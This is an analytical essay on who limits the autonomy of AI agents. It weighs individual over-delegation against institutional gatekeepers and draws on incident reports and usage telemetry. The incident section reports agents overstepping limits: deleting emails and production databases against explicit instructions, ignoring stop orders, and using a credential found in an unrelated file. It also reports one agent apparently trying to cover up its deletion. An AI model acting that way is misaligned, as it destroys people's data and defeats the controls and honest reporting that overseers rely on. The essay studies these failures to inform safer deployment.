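# Individual recklessness and institutional limits in delegating work to AI agents

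## Who decides how much an AI agent may do?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or moving money, toward a goal someone has given it. In the autumn of 2026, some customers of large American banks accepted the risk of giving agents their account usernames and passwords so that the agents could log in and act for them. The banks did not accept that risk and began blocking the agents. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for the news site Axios that most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts, whatever the customer has permitted.

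Some people give AI agents more freedom than the agents can handle, and the results make news. Some commentators on AI safety cite these cases as proof that human caution will not limit AI autonomy. Others reply that organizations, courts and regulators make the decisions with the largest stakes, and that these institutions may behave quite differently from a single user.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

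Permitted autonomy is what an agent may do without a person's approval, which is separate from what it is able to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, describes systems with broad permissions that perform poorly on long tasks, and very capable systems that work under close supervision.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, turned the distinction into a scale. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate the scale by changing only the user's role, while keeping the same model, computer, tools (a browser, code execution and document writing) and request. The request is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

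1. Operator: the user plans and drives the work, while the agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on request and completes lines of code.
2. Collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and carries out the work over a long stretch and asks the user for preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over.
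4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that requires the user's consent.
5. Observer: the agent does everything and delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the same agent could run at any of the five levels. A mediocre agent left alone with a simple, well-defined chore has much more autonomy than an excellent one that must consult its user before every action.

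Other researchers use "autonomy" to describe an agent's ability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex class of task on which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. Feng and colleagues come close to this definition themselves when they propose testing autonomy by running the agent alone, then adding user involvement step by step until it passes a threshold. Such a test shows how much freedom an agent can handle but not how much anyone has given it, and the dispute is about the gap between the two.

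How much freedom an agent can be given depends on its reliability, and its average success rate is a poor guide to reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four parts. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result when it repeats a task, robust if it copes with reworded instructions and failing tools, predictable if its stated confidence matches its success rate, and safe if its failures do limited harm.

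Their measure of consistency shows why this differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over tasks. Two agents that each succeed half the time can therefore score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. Once users know which half the first agent does well, they can safely give it that work, but the second agent has no tasks it does reliably. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed. Those models predate the strongest agents of late 2026, so the scores may have changed, but the definition is still useful.

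Over-delegation is giving an agent more permitted autonomy than its reliability on the task and the cost of its errors justify. Suppose an agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, and checking an action would catch the mistake but takes a dollar's worth of the user's time. If a mistake costs $20 to repair, an unchecked action loses 20 cents on average, so skipping the check is sensible. If a mistake costs $5,000, the average loss is $50, and skipping the check is over-delegation even though the agent is just as reliable. In practice, users rarely know how much a mistake will cost. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and some are catastrophic, so a user learns little about the expensive failures from a long run of harmless ones.

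A customer deciding whether to use an agent may consider only their own losses, while a bank has its liability and deposits to protect. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reported that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle money into products that pay more. A bank that refuses an agent may therefore have different things to lose, so its refusal is not, on its own, evidence that institutions judge an agent's reliability better than individuals do.

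### The argument and the objection

The argument from individual recklessness has three steps.

1. If human caution limited the autonomy of AI agents, people would not give agents more freedom than their reliability warrants.
2. Some people plainly do.
3. So human caution will not limit the autonomy of AI agents.

It challenges the idea that AI agents tend to be allowed to do less than they reliably can because people are reluctant to delegate to them.

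Premise 2 is hard to deny, and it is supported by experimental evidence as well as news stories. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw permission prompts for an agent's actions, some of which overreached. With ordinary step-by-step approval, participants let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about (40%). With user-written permission policies, they let through 133 of 199 (67%). The comparison was exploratory, and people may take less care in an experiment than when their own money is at stake. Still, participants often allowed overreaching actions even when asked directly about them.

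The word "people" in premise 1 is ambiguous. If it means everybody, one careless user is enough to complete the argument, but the premise is false. Every road with a speed limit has some drivers who exceed it, yet the limit still slows traffic. If "people" means those who decide about the uses that matter, premise 1 becomes reasonable, but premise 2 must then be about them too. The evidence usually offered for premise 2 is about individual users, so it doesn't establish the conclusion, which is about what institutions will allow. The conclusion could still be true, since institutions may turn out to be just as careless.

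The importance of the objection depends on how one reads the conclusion. If the conclusion is only about some people, a single well-documented case proves it, but hardly anyone would dispute it and little follows from it.

The claim that most people delegate recklessly needs evidence about rates, which is limited and mixed. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked software developers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much autonomy they give coding agents in 11 kinds of work. For testing, 53% gave one of the top two ratings, compared with 34% for planning. Differences between developers explained much more of the variation than differences between kinds of work, but the two together explained only about 30% of it. One developer's habits are therefore a weak guide to another's. The ratings also don't show whether developers delegate too much, because a high level of autonomy may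 be appropriate for testing.

Outside software, Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* that the firm blocks few agents. He thought this was because people aren't using them that way in their financial lives. A brokerage can count only the agents it detects, so his remark is weak evidence that people are not rushing to give agents their passwords.

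The third reading concerns consequential deployments, which are uses of agents in which errors can do large or irreversible harm, often to people who did not choose the agent. An agent that approves loans or adjusts the settings of a power grid would be an example. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a study by legal scholars, uses the term "recipient" for a person who experiences such a system's actions without having had any part in producing them. Recipients are affected by what the lender or grid operator allows, and by what others allow the lender or grid operator, but not by how cautious or reckless some other user is at home. This is the reading that would make the argument important for AI safety, but the individual cases support it least directly.

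The argument also draws a forecast from Premise 2, which describes only the present. If agents become more reliable, permissions that are reckless today may become reasonable, even if people are no more or less careful than they are now.

### Six deciders and the strictest gate

Six parties can limit what an agent does. Starting from the one closest to it:

- The user configures the agent, choosing among the settings on offer and marking which actions need approval.
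- The employer, or whoever else deploys the agent, can forbid uses outright, as Morgan Stanley did when it said that its own agents would not make decisions on portfolios, according to Cyprus Mail's *major banks accelerate adoption of autonomous agentic ai* (2026).
- The counterparty, meaning the bank, shop or platform on the other side of an action, can refuse the agent or admit it on conditions. The German bank Scalable Capital, as Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported, lets AI assistants place trades that the user has approved but not withdraw money.
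- The insurer prices the risk, and can make a careless deployment expensive or leave it without cover.
- The court assigns blame after a harm, which changes what everyone else will risk the next time.
- The regulator can license, demanding tests or certificates before anyone puts a system to use, as British law does for self-driving vehicles.

Everyone but the user is a gatekeeper, an institution that can allow, condition, price or forbid other people's use of an agent. The developer differs slightly from the other gatekeepers because it has already decided which settings exist. Feng and colleagues propose giving outsiders a say in that decision through "autonomy certificates". A third party would test an agent and state the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A change to the tools or the environment could void the certificate.

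Insurers and courts influence what agents may do less directly than the others. They seldom stop an action as it happens, but they change what it will cost, and someone else then tightens or loosens the rules. For example, uncertainty about liability is keeping Bank of America strict. Albu reported that the bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops protocols to settle who is liable for payments that an AI has authorized.

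An agent may do only what the strictest of these permissions allows. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for organizations that deploy agents, requires demonstrated technical support, permission under law, contract and the organization's own policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. If any one of these is missing, the deployment should not go ahead. A user may want an agent to run a company's payments unsupervised, and the employer may agree, but if the bank grants read-only access, the agent can only read balances.

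An agent may take an action without a person's approval only if every party that sets limits on it allows that action, so the combined limit can be tighter than any one party's limit. If an employer allows payments under $500 and the bank allows payments to existing payees, the agent may make only payments under $500 to existing payees without approval.

An AI agent may do only what every party with control over it permits. A user cannot expand that set of actions alone, however willing they are, and one cautious institution can shrink it. This weakens the argument that caution will not limit consequential deployments because individuals are reckless. Anyone making this argument would have to show that every party is permissive, and a careless user is evidence about only one of them.

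But this reasoning holds only where the gates exist and work. Somebody who runs an agent on their own files at home has no employer or counterparty to satisfy, and probably no insurer who knows about it. Criminals don't ask for anyone's permission. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly breached at least 27 organizations, with only the victims' own security to stop them.

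Other controls exist, but they can also fail. An agent that logs in with a customer's password looks much like the customer, and Mills reported that many banks cannot tell whether the user is directing an agent's activity in an account. A bank that refuses agents can therefore block only those it detects. Human approval can fail too, if the person approving has stopped reading the proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats an agent whose approvals are a formality as more autonomous than the policy states, and proposes checking how long reviewers take, how often they reject or edit a proposal, and whether they notice errors that testers have planted.

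Even a diligent gatekeeper can also be badly informed. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while users know how they will use the models but may never hear how they fail. An agent could pass every gate in the list because each gatekeeper assumed that another had checked what it could not see itself.

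## What happened in the best-known cases, and who had made the decision?

Much of the evidence that people give agents too much freedom comes from news stories about lost data. Five of the best known concern a startup's database (July 2025), a Meta researcher's inbox (February 2026), a car rental software company's database (April 2026), a programmer's 48,000 files (September 2026) and a season of Swedish reality television (October 2026). The cases differ in who could limit the agent and whether that person knew what they were allowing, though they are easy to retell as one story about a person who trusted an agent and regretted it.

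### People risking their own files

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and is most useful when it has access to everything there, including email, calendar and messaging apps. In late February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, was trying it on her inbox. She had told it to "confirm before acting", according to her posts, quoted by the computer security news site Krebs on Security (2026). It began deleting messages in bulk anyway. She used her phone to order it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of failures in people's dealings with agents, reports that it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she shut it down.

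Yue seems to have made this decision alone. She works for Meta, but the inbox was a Gmail account, and neither source reports that Meta was involved. Her safeguards were a typed instruction and the ability to interrupt the agent, and both failed.

The programmer's case is similar, though the evidence is weaker. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (2026) noted that the post is no longer on Reddit, so readers can no longer fully check the one account on which the story rests.

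According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something"), the developer was working on software that analyzes historical data on stock options. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repairs went well. For the last one, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, traces the error to a cleanup script that the agent had written, which did not recognize the links. The script followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, only about 7,300 of which it was supposed to delete.

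The developer used Git, a system that stores earlier versions of a project's files, but the agent also deleted its local store. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. A copy on another machine would have survived. A bot that summarizes Reddit threads reported that commenters thought he had neglected basic development practice.

Both users risked mainly their own property, and no employer, bank or insurer appears in either account.

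### Founders with nobody above them

In July 2025, a company founder was using a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and running software. He had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent nevertheless ran destructive commands on the live system and deleted the company's production database, which its working product depended on. Wang and colleagues quote a message in which the agent acknowledged acting without permission and during the freeze. The message is useful evidence because someone who has lost data has a reason to exaggerate how clearly they forbade the deletion. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) recalls that the founder also said the agent had tried to cover up what it had done.

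The database in this case belonged to a company, though the case is usually told as a story about a user. The user was the company's founder and set its rules, so the employer provided no check separate from the user's own.

PocketOS is the best documented of the five cases, because both the customer and the vendor published long accounts. The company makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, told his side in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On a Friday in April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for trying out changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The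 volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Nobody had given the agent a credential for this, but it found an API token (a string of characters that lets software act on an account) in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete data and would never have stored it if he had known.

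In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The token had access to everything in the account, the broadest level that Railway offers. Crane says that every Railway token has full power, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets*, a commentary from a site about software blunders, supports part of each account. Railway did offer narrower tokens, but even the narrowest allowed any action within one environment, so a token for changing the production system's domains could also delete that system's data.

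Crane had also set rules. The agent's instructions, partly from Cursor and partly from PocketOS, prohibited destructive commands the user had not requested. The rule the agent quoted afterwards refers to git commands, and a call to Railway is not a git command. A careful human engineer would surely have understood the rule to cover deleting a database. But the rule was only text in a prompt, and Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation.

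The losses turned out to be smaller than they first seemed. Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so the deletion removed them too, and the newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. When he published his post, about 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all of it, and explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups offsite.

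Some retellings make the case sound more deliberate than it was. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production code. Neither Crane nor Railway describes such a decision. Crane had contacted lawyers and had an obvious interest in blaming his vendors, so his word alone would not be enough. But Railway, which had the opposite interest, agrees that the agent found the token by itself and that the token's power was easy to miss.

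PocketOS is a small business, and the people it harmed had not chosen the agent. The rental companies had bought reservation software, and the drivers at their counters had probably never heard of PocketOS. The case is therefore a modest example of a consequential deployment, and it matters more to the argument from recklessness than a lost inbox does. Yet Crane describes nobody at PocketOS whose job was to check what the company's tokens could do, and he created the token himself. Railway was the only separate party that could have stopped the deletion, and its API let the request through.

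In two of the best-known "individual" cases, a small organization made the decision, and no second person had to agree. These cases are good evidence that such organizations can expose their customers to an agent's mistakes, but much weaker evidence about banks or hospitals, where someone other than the user usually controls access.

### The television season

The television case is the only one of the five in which the decision was reportedly made inside an organization working for a larger one, and it may not have involved an agent at all. On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The premiere was about a month away. According to Örn's summary of the report the same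 day, in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4, the broadcaster, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI.

Mia Lindqvist, TV4's program director, then said that the cause was still unclear and that the main problem was the production company's backup, which had not worked. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to move the premiere to 2027. Gil reported that TV4 later told Aftonbladet its investigation had found that the cause was "the human factor" at the production company, "not AI". Priestley (2026) repeated the denial a few days later in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

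TV4 had commissioned the show, so it was not a neutral investigator, but it named its spokespeople and announced a finding, while the claim about an agent comes from unidentified people. The case should not count as evidence about AI agents unless new information comes out. If the original report was right, the decision was made by a company with servers, staff and a client who could have set conditions. The case would then be evidence about organizations, which the argument from individual recklessness lacks.

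Amazon's cloud division provides a stronger example of an employee's agent going wrong inside an organization. Its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access and took a service offline.

### What the users had knowingly allowed

| Case | Who could have limited the agent | What they had forbidden | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Yue | Acting without confirmation | The agent ignored the instruction and her orders to stop |
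| 48,000 files | The developer | Changing the original files | The agent's script followed links to the originals |
| Replit | The founder | Any change during the freeze | The agent ignored the freeze |
| PocketOS | The founder, and Railway | Destructive commands that nobody had requested | The agent found a token with powers the founder did not know about |
| *The Challenge Sverige* | The production company | Unknown | TV4 blames human error and says no AI was involved |

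A user over-delegates knowingly when they understand what the agent may do unsupervised, have some idea of how often it fails and how much harm a failure would do, and let it go ahead anyway. Only this shows a willingness to take the risk. None of the four cases that clearly involve an agent fits this description well, because in each the user had told the agent not to do the kind of thing it then did.

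The users can still be faulted for carelessness. Yue and the Replit founder trusted the agent to obey a typed prohibition. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition in a prompt against other requests and remains able to violate it. A firmer limit would have been to withhold the power to delete, for instance by giving the agent read-only access or a copy of the data. These users were willing to leave the agent able to delete data, restrained only by an instruction, but not to let it delete anything without asking.

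Crane's position is different again, because he did not know that the capability was there. One can blame him for storing a powerful token in an ordinary file, but he did not decide to let anyone use it to cause damage.

A defender of the argument from recklessness could reply that people's caution does not matter if it fails to stop an agent from deleting the database. I think this reply is partly right, and a better argument than the original. But it is an argument about weak controls, which have a different remedy from recklessness. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours and customers can undo them in the meantime. This change protects users without requiring them to be more careful, but it would be of little use to them if they did not mind losing their data.

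Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time. By 2026 anyone who followed the news could know that an agent had deleted a database despite explicit instructions, and a director of AI safety is better placed than most to know it. Crane lists earlier failures of Cursor, including one in December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. He may have found these examples only after his own loss. A founder who reads his post and changes nothing would be much closer to knowingly over-delegating than Crane was.

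Users who have had no accident provide better evidence of willingness. Krebs on Security quotes the security firm Snyk describing people who run whole companies through OpenClaw, and engineers who leave it fixing tests and submitting code while they are away from their desks. These people plainly mean to let the agent act alone. Whether they are reckless depends on how much harm its mistakes would do, which the testimonials don't cover. James Wilson, technology editor of the security news show *Risky Business*, told the same site that far too many people install OpenClaw on personal devices without isolating it from the rest of the machine. This is an experienced observer's impression, not a count, and it doesn't show how many of those people understand the risk and how many have never thought about it.

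### How an agent's setup shapes its failures

Four accidents are a small basis for any pattern, but Wang and colleagues studied a larger set. They searched 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents, as of June 2026, looking for agents by product name, tag and words in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against the news reports behind it and kept 695. In the other 255, the system was not an agent, it had caused no actual failure or harm, or the trouble had not arisen in its dealings with people.

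The researchers then sorted the incidents by what had broken down between the person and the agent, settling on 12 failure modes after more than 16 rounds of revision. They also coded each incident for autonomy. Low autonomy means the user takes part in every contribution the agent makes, and high autonomy means the agent takes the lead while the user only delegates, approves or observes. To test the scheme, two of the researchers independently coded a fifth of the incidents. They agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (kappa 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance) and fairly well to very well on the failure modes (0.74 to 0.93).

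In total, 453 incidents were low-autonomy and 242 were high-autonomy. The columns below add up to more than these totals because one incident could involve several modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **While the agent works** | | |
| People do not know that it is an AI, or what role it has | 63 | 25 |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
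| Users cannot see what it is doing | 19 | 19 |
| Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 |
| It does more than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| **When something goes wrong** | | |
| Nobody notices the error in time | 114 | 38 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no chance to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop it or hand over to a human fails | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
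| **Over time** | | |
| Its behavior drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Its authority extends beyond the original purpose | 16 | 28 |
| Users come to depend on it | 49 | 5 |

These are counts of published reports, and the researchers draw no conclusion from differences in their size. They argue that all 12 modes appear in both columns but take different forms. When a low-autonomy agent does more than the user asked, the result is usually a bad output. For example, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. At high autonomy, the result can be an action, as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31.

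Mistakes by AI systems can also be hard to repair. Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the correction lasted three days. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's cache when it deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery mostly failed. Sometimes the mistake affects a stranger, as when an agent exploring a booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not put them back.

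Wang and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that what a user can see, stop and undo depends on the deployment configuration as well as the model. They use "configuration" to mean how much the agent completes between points of human involvement, whether any such point comes before the step that matters, and whether anyone can reverse that step. Yue could see the deletions but could not stop them from her phone. Crane's agent finished in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in, so the outcome depended on whether Railway could undo the deletion.

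The study supports this conclusion less directly than an experiment would, because the researchers compared incidents involving different models and tasks instead of running one agent in two configurations. They also go too far when they write that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails rather than whether it fails. Their collection contains only failures, so it can show that failures happen at low autonomy, but not whether they happen less often there.

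The PocketOS case comes close to the missing experiment. Before the incident, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard could undo it within 48 hours, while the same deletion through the API was immediate and could not be undone. Railway had chosen to treat the two routes differently. Crane had chosen where to keep the token, and Cursor had supplied some of the rules that the agent broke. Wang and colleagues argue that part of the responsibility for such failures belongs to whoever configured the deployment. At PocketOS, that means at least three parties, only one of whom was the user.

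## What can a vivid case show about anyone else's decisions?

A vivid case is a single, detailed incident that spreads because it is striking, whether or not it is typical. The PocketOS deletion, with the agent's written "confession", is one. A reader might infer from such a case that

- over-delegation happens,
- over-delegation is common, or
- a different kind of decision-maker, such as a bank or a hospital, will over-delegate too.

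One well-documented case can establish that over-delegation happens. Showing that it is common also requires knowing how many people used agents without over-delegating, which news stories don't report. Concluding anything about a hospital requires a reason to think that hospitals make decisions the way the person in the story did. It is doubtful that the best-known cases even involve people knowingly over-delegating, but suppose that they all clearly did.

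### How many careless users does a news story imply?

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, participants heard a list of 39 names, either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or the reverse, and judged whether it contained more women or more men. Of 99 participants, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. The shortcut often works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but famous and dramatic things are easier to recall too. Someone who can name four people whose agents destroyed their data, and nobody whose agent tidied a folder without incident, will probably overestimate how often agents destroy data.

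Selective reporting would mislead even a reader with a perfect memory, because uneventful sessions give people nothing to write about. Whether an accident becomes public may also depend on who suffers the loss. A founder may publicize it to put pressure on a vendor, while a large company may prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of misbehavior by the company's agents, including one that deleted remote branches of a code project after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Outsiders know about these incidents because Anthropic chose to describe them. News coverage therefore exaggerates how often sessions end in disaster, but it may also hide more of the accidents inside organizations than of those at home, so a shortage of stories about careless banks is only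 weak evidence that banks are careful.

A simple formula shows what a count of stories can and cannot reveal:

expected news stories = sessions × share that are reckless × chance that a reckless session ends in disaster × chance that a disaster is reported

The numbers below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that one reckless session in 10,000 ends in disaster and half of all disasters make the news.

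| | Heavy use, rare recklessness | Light use, common recklessness |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 million | 10 million |
| Share that are reckless | 0.1% | 1% |
| Reckless sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Disasters | 10 | 10 |
| News stories | 5 | 5 |

A reader who counts five stories cannot tell these two situations apart, although recklessness is ten times as common in one as in the other. At best, the reader can use the count to estimate the number of reckless sessions, but only by knowing how often disasters happen and get reported. If only one disaster in 20 made the news, five stories would imply a million reckless sessions instead of 100,000.

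A rising number of stories is just as ambiguous. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the number of people using Claude Code doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If new users behaved like existing ones, accidents would double too, without anyone becoming less careful.

### How much should stories about users change a view of institutions?

We could know the exact rate of recklessness among individual users and still not know what institutions do. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. It multiplies the prior odds of the belief by the probability of the observation if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false.

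Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that institutions restrain AI agents in consequential deployments and that they do not. This person then reads five stories about careless individuals. Such stories would be likely either way, because people can let agents loose on their own inboxes however strict the banks are. They might be slightly more likely if institutions were unrestrained, since employers and platforms would then prevent fewer accidents. For illustration, let the probability of seeing the five stories be 0.90 if institutions are restrained and 0.95 if they are not. The new probability that institutions are unrestrained is

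(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The five stories have raised the belief from 50% to about 51%. Ten independent batches of five such stories, each as informative as the first, would raise it only to about 63%.

Now suppose the person observes something that has a probability of 0.1 if institutions are restrained and 0.4 if they are not. The observation is not very probable in either case, but it is four times as probable if institutions are unrestrained, so it alone raises the person's belief that they are unrestrained from 50% to 80%.

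The ratio for a news story would be larger if institutional restraint would probably have prevented the accident. One example would be a story about a hospital whose safety committee knowingly approved an unreliable agent, because this would rarely happen at restrained hospitals. The PocketOS case partly fits, because the hosting company's system carried out a destructive request without asking for confirmation, so it is better evidence about counterparties than the loss of a private inbox is. The ratio would also be larger if carelessness in users and in institutions had a common cause, because finding one would then make the other more likely.

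Surveys of organizations are more direct evidence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. If both figures describe the same organizations, at least 21% let agents act without sign-off and can't audit everything they do. But a careful company might well let an agent sort support tickets without sign-off, so the 70% would not be very surprising even if institutions were restrained. The survey should change a reader's view more than five stories about individuals do, but how much depends on what the agents were allowed to do.

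### What ordinary users allow

Telemetry, the usage data a product sends back to its maker, includes the uneventful sessions that newspapers leave out. Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code, where the company can follow whole sessions, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without manual approval, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent from start to stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

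That is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some people may only have been changing a setting they never liked. Most interruptions were not obviously about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt more often are at least paying attention, but that helps little when a deletion happens as fast as the one at PocketOS.

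The API figures describe individual tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and not Claude Code users. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, though this fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring about the typical action, but the sample contained 998,481 calls, so 0.8% is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. Even a tiny share of such a large total can regularly produce disasters that make the news.

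Anthropic concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of the evidence is that the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer than people let them. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

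Anthropic also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate is based on how long a person would need and the 45 seconds is how long the agent ran.

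If the overhang is real, it fits the idea of a willingness brake, which is that human reluctance tends to keep agents' permitted autonomy below what they can reliably handle. The typical user would then be giving agents too little freedom, the opposite of what the vivid cases suggest. But an agent that fails half the time at five-hour tasks cannot reliably do them, so METR's estimate overstates how much freedom the agent's reliability would justify. Short turns may also reflect small requests, since a user who wants one line changed gets a short turn however much they trust the agent. Anthropic also sells agents and benefits if its customers conclude they should delegate more.

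Even if people delegate too little work to AI agents on average, a small minority could be far too bold, and that minority would supply most of the stories.

The data have other limits. They come from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering. Claude classified the data, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the real level of oversight was probably lower than reported. But customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Anthropic also could not always distinguish real actions from tests, and several of the riskiest-looking groups of actions seem to have been security evaluations.

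Newer usage data makes it harder to equate delegation with carelessness. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per prompt from novices and about 12 per prompt from experts, where expertise means knowledge of the task, not coding skill. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise achieved verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. The people who got the most unsupervised work from each prompt were therefore also the best placed to direct the agent and notice its errors.

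By the summer of 2026, many people were giving coding agents broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. It also reports that 62% of users had, at least once, either bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands in the shell, the text interface through which a program can do almost anything on a computer. These figures don't show how many of those people delegated too much, which depends on what the agent could reach and whether the user had backups. For example, someone who bypasses every check inside an isolated copy of a project may risk only lost time.

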